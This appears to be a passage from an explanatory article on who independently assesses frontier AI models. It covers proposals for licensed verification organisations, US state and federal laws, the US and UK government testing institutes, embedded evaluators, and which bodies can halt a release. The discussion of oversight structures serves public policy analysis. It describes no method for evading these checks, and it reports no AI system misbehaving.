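Kalkar and colleagues would give the public less than the GovAI researchers would. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a formal statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limitations. Companies might share more with an IVO if the full report were not made public. But outside scientists could not check the IVO's reasoning, whereas they could check the reasoning in CERN's report on the Large Hadron Collider.

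All these bodies would need experts. Kalkar and colleagues accept that qualified evaluators are few and that many are already staff or contractors of AI companies. OSHA could not find enough staff to separate even two jobs. A designation body without its own experts might judge IVOs by their paperwork. The proposal also ties each finding to one version of a system and one use, so an IVO would have to reassess a system after every significant change, and leading companies may release several models in a few months.

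The researchers also want IVOs to look beyond catastrophes to everyday harms, such as unfair decisions about job applicants. Otherwise, they argue, AI companies will in effect decide which dangers count. This is a fair point, but the wider scope would spread a small number of experts over far more systems. Two of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that could benefit from a larger market for evaluations.

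### What the laws require

By October 2026, three states had passed laws that create or require independent assessment, and Congress was considering others. This table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey. The first three rows are laws, and the last two are proposals.

| Measure | Who must accept an assessment | Who approves the assessors |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency |
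| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No agency named, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | The state's Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot with up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | The US Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body |

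California's law creates a way to recognise good assessors but doesn't require companies to use them. A related California law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification, because a verified company may be able to use the result in its defence if it is sued. This could also encourage companies to seek a lenient independent verification organisation (IVO), though Connecticut limits this by choosing the IVOs and setting the standards itself.

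Illinois is the only one of the three that requires companies to be audited. As Charnock and colleagues describe the law, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its requirements, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company writes that framework, so an auditor might confirm that the company has met every legal requirement without judging whether its plan would prevent a disaster. The auditor's role would be closer to an accountant's than to that of the engineers who approve repairs to American submarines.

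The two federal proposals in the table would require more frequent assessments of catastrophic risks. The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws on AI and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would make it safer for an IVO to criticise a rich company, but would remove one penalty for a careless favourable report.

AI companies are trying to influence these rules. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The threshold would keep officials from interfering over minor faults. But requiring the risk to be imminent could be a problem, since experts disagree about how close the danger is, and waiting until it is obvious may leave too little time to act.

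Another discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could have an embedded evaluator's access without needing the company's permission to stay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the owners have to give them office space. The draft would protect evaluators from company pressure, but they would still have to answer to someone in the government.

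### Government testers and their masters

Curi reports that the White House has so far preferred to let the industry find ways to police itself. One official argued that the companies have the most expertise and are free to slow their models down if they think the situation is so dire. Some officials also regard the existing evaluators as too close to the leading AI companies, though that objection would apply even more to companies policing themselves.

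The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, under President Joe Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name. He told it to test for national security risks, but also to help American companies and protect them from burdensome regulation by foreign governments. CAISI therefore has a dual role, as the Atomic Energy Commission had, because it both tests the industry's products and defends its interests abroad.

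Politicians have also influenced what the centre studies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on the centre to examine whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's views. That September CAISI published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Lutnick presented it as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The tests may have been sound, but the administration had chosen a subject on which an unfavourable result suited it, and the report does not show how the centre would treat an equally unfavourable finding about a leading American model.

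CAISI does not depend on AI companies for its budget, so it is more independent of them than most private evaluators are. However, its leaders work under a cabinet member and have less protection than the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose own independence is now in doubt. If Congress gives CAISI or the Commerce Department the power to license IVOs, licensing would protect the public from incompetent assessors. It would also expose competent ones to political pressure, because a president who dislikes certain evaluators could try to keep them out.

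Britain's AI Security Institute has a stronger reputation for expertise. The government set it up in 2023 and has hired more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies. It has tested many models before their release and publishes its own research. It can also work with government specialists who know secrets that companies do not. OpenAI concedes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, so a government team may know more about that danger than the company that made the model.

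No law sets out the institute's powers or protects its existence. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. Ministers have promised to establish it in law but have not done so. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, and it cannot stop a release. Its experts may therefore have to stay on good terms with companies to see the next model.

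Ministers can change the work of the UK's AI Security Institute. In February 2025 they replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. Later that year the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had previously worked at OpenAI, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her appointment lets someone who understands the dangers advise the prime minister directly, but it also ties the institute more closely to the politicians in power.

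A statute could give the institute a right to test models, a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss and a duty to publish its results. Politics would still influence the institute's work, because Parliament would decide what it examines and how much money it has. Some political influence is appropriate, since elected officials should decide how much risk to accept.

### Who knows enough, and who can stop a release

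| Assessors | What they know | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety officers and councils | The technology, in great detail | Chief executives and boards |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Strong on AI and its dangers, but reliant on staff for information | OpenAI's mission, under agreements with two attorneys general |
| Embedded evaluators | How AI models fail, plus whatever the company lets them see | Their own organisations, though the company controls access |
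| IVOs | Varies, with minimum standards set by the licensing body | The licensing body, and the company too if it pays them |
| CAISI | AI testing and national security | The commerce secretary, and through him the president |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | AI testing and some classified dangers | Ministers, though companies control access |

METR's team at Anthropic probably comes closest to combining the two kinds of protection, since it has expertise and employee-like access but doesn't work for the company. However, Anthropic invited the team in and could presumably ask it to leave. Government evaluators with a legal right to stay would be harder to remove, but they would be as useful only if officials could recruit people as skilled as METR's and let them publish unfavorable findings.

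Almost none of these assessors can stop a model. OpenAI's committee can, but it is part of the organisation that makes the model. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. None of the three US state laws gives an outside assessor a veto, so a company could publish a warning from its embedded evaluators in full and still release the model.
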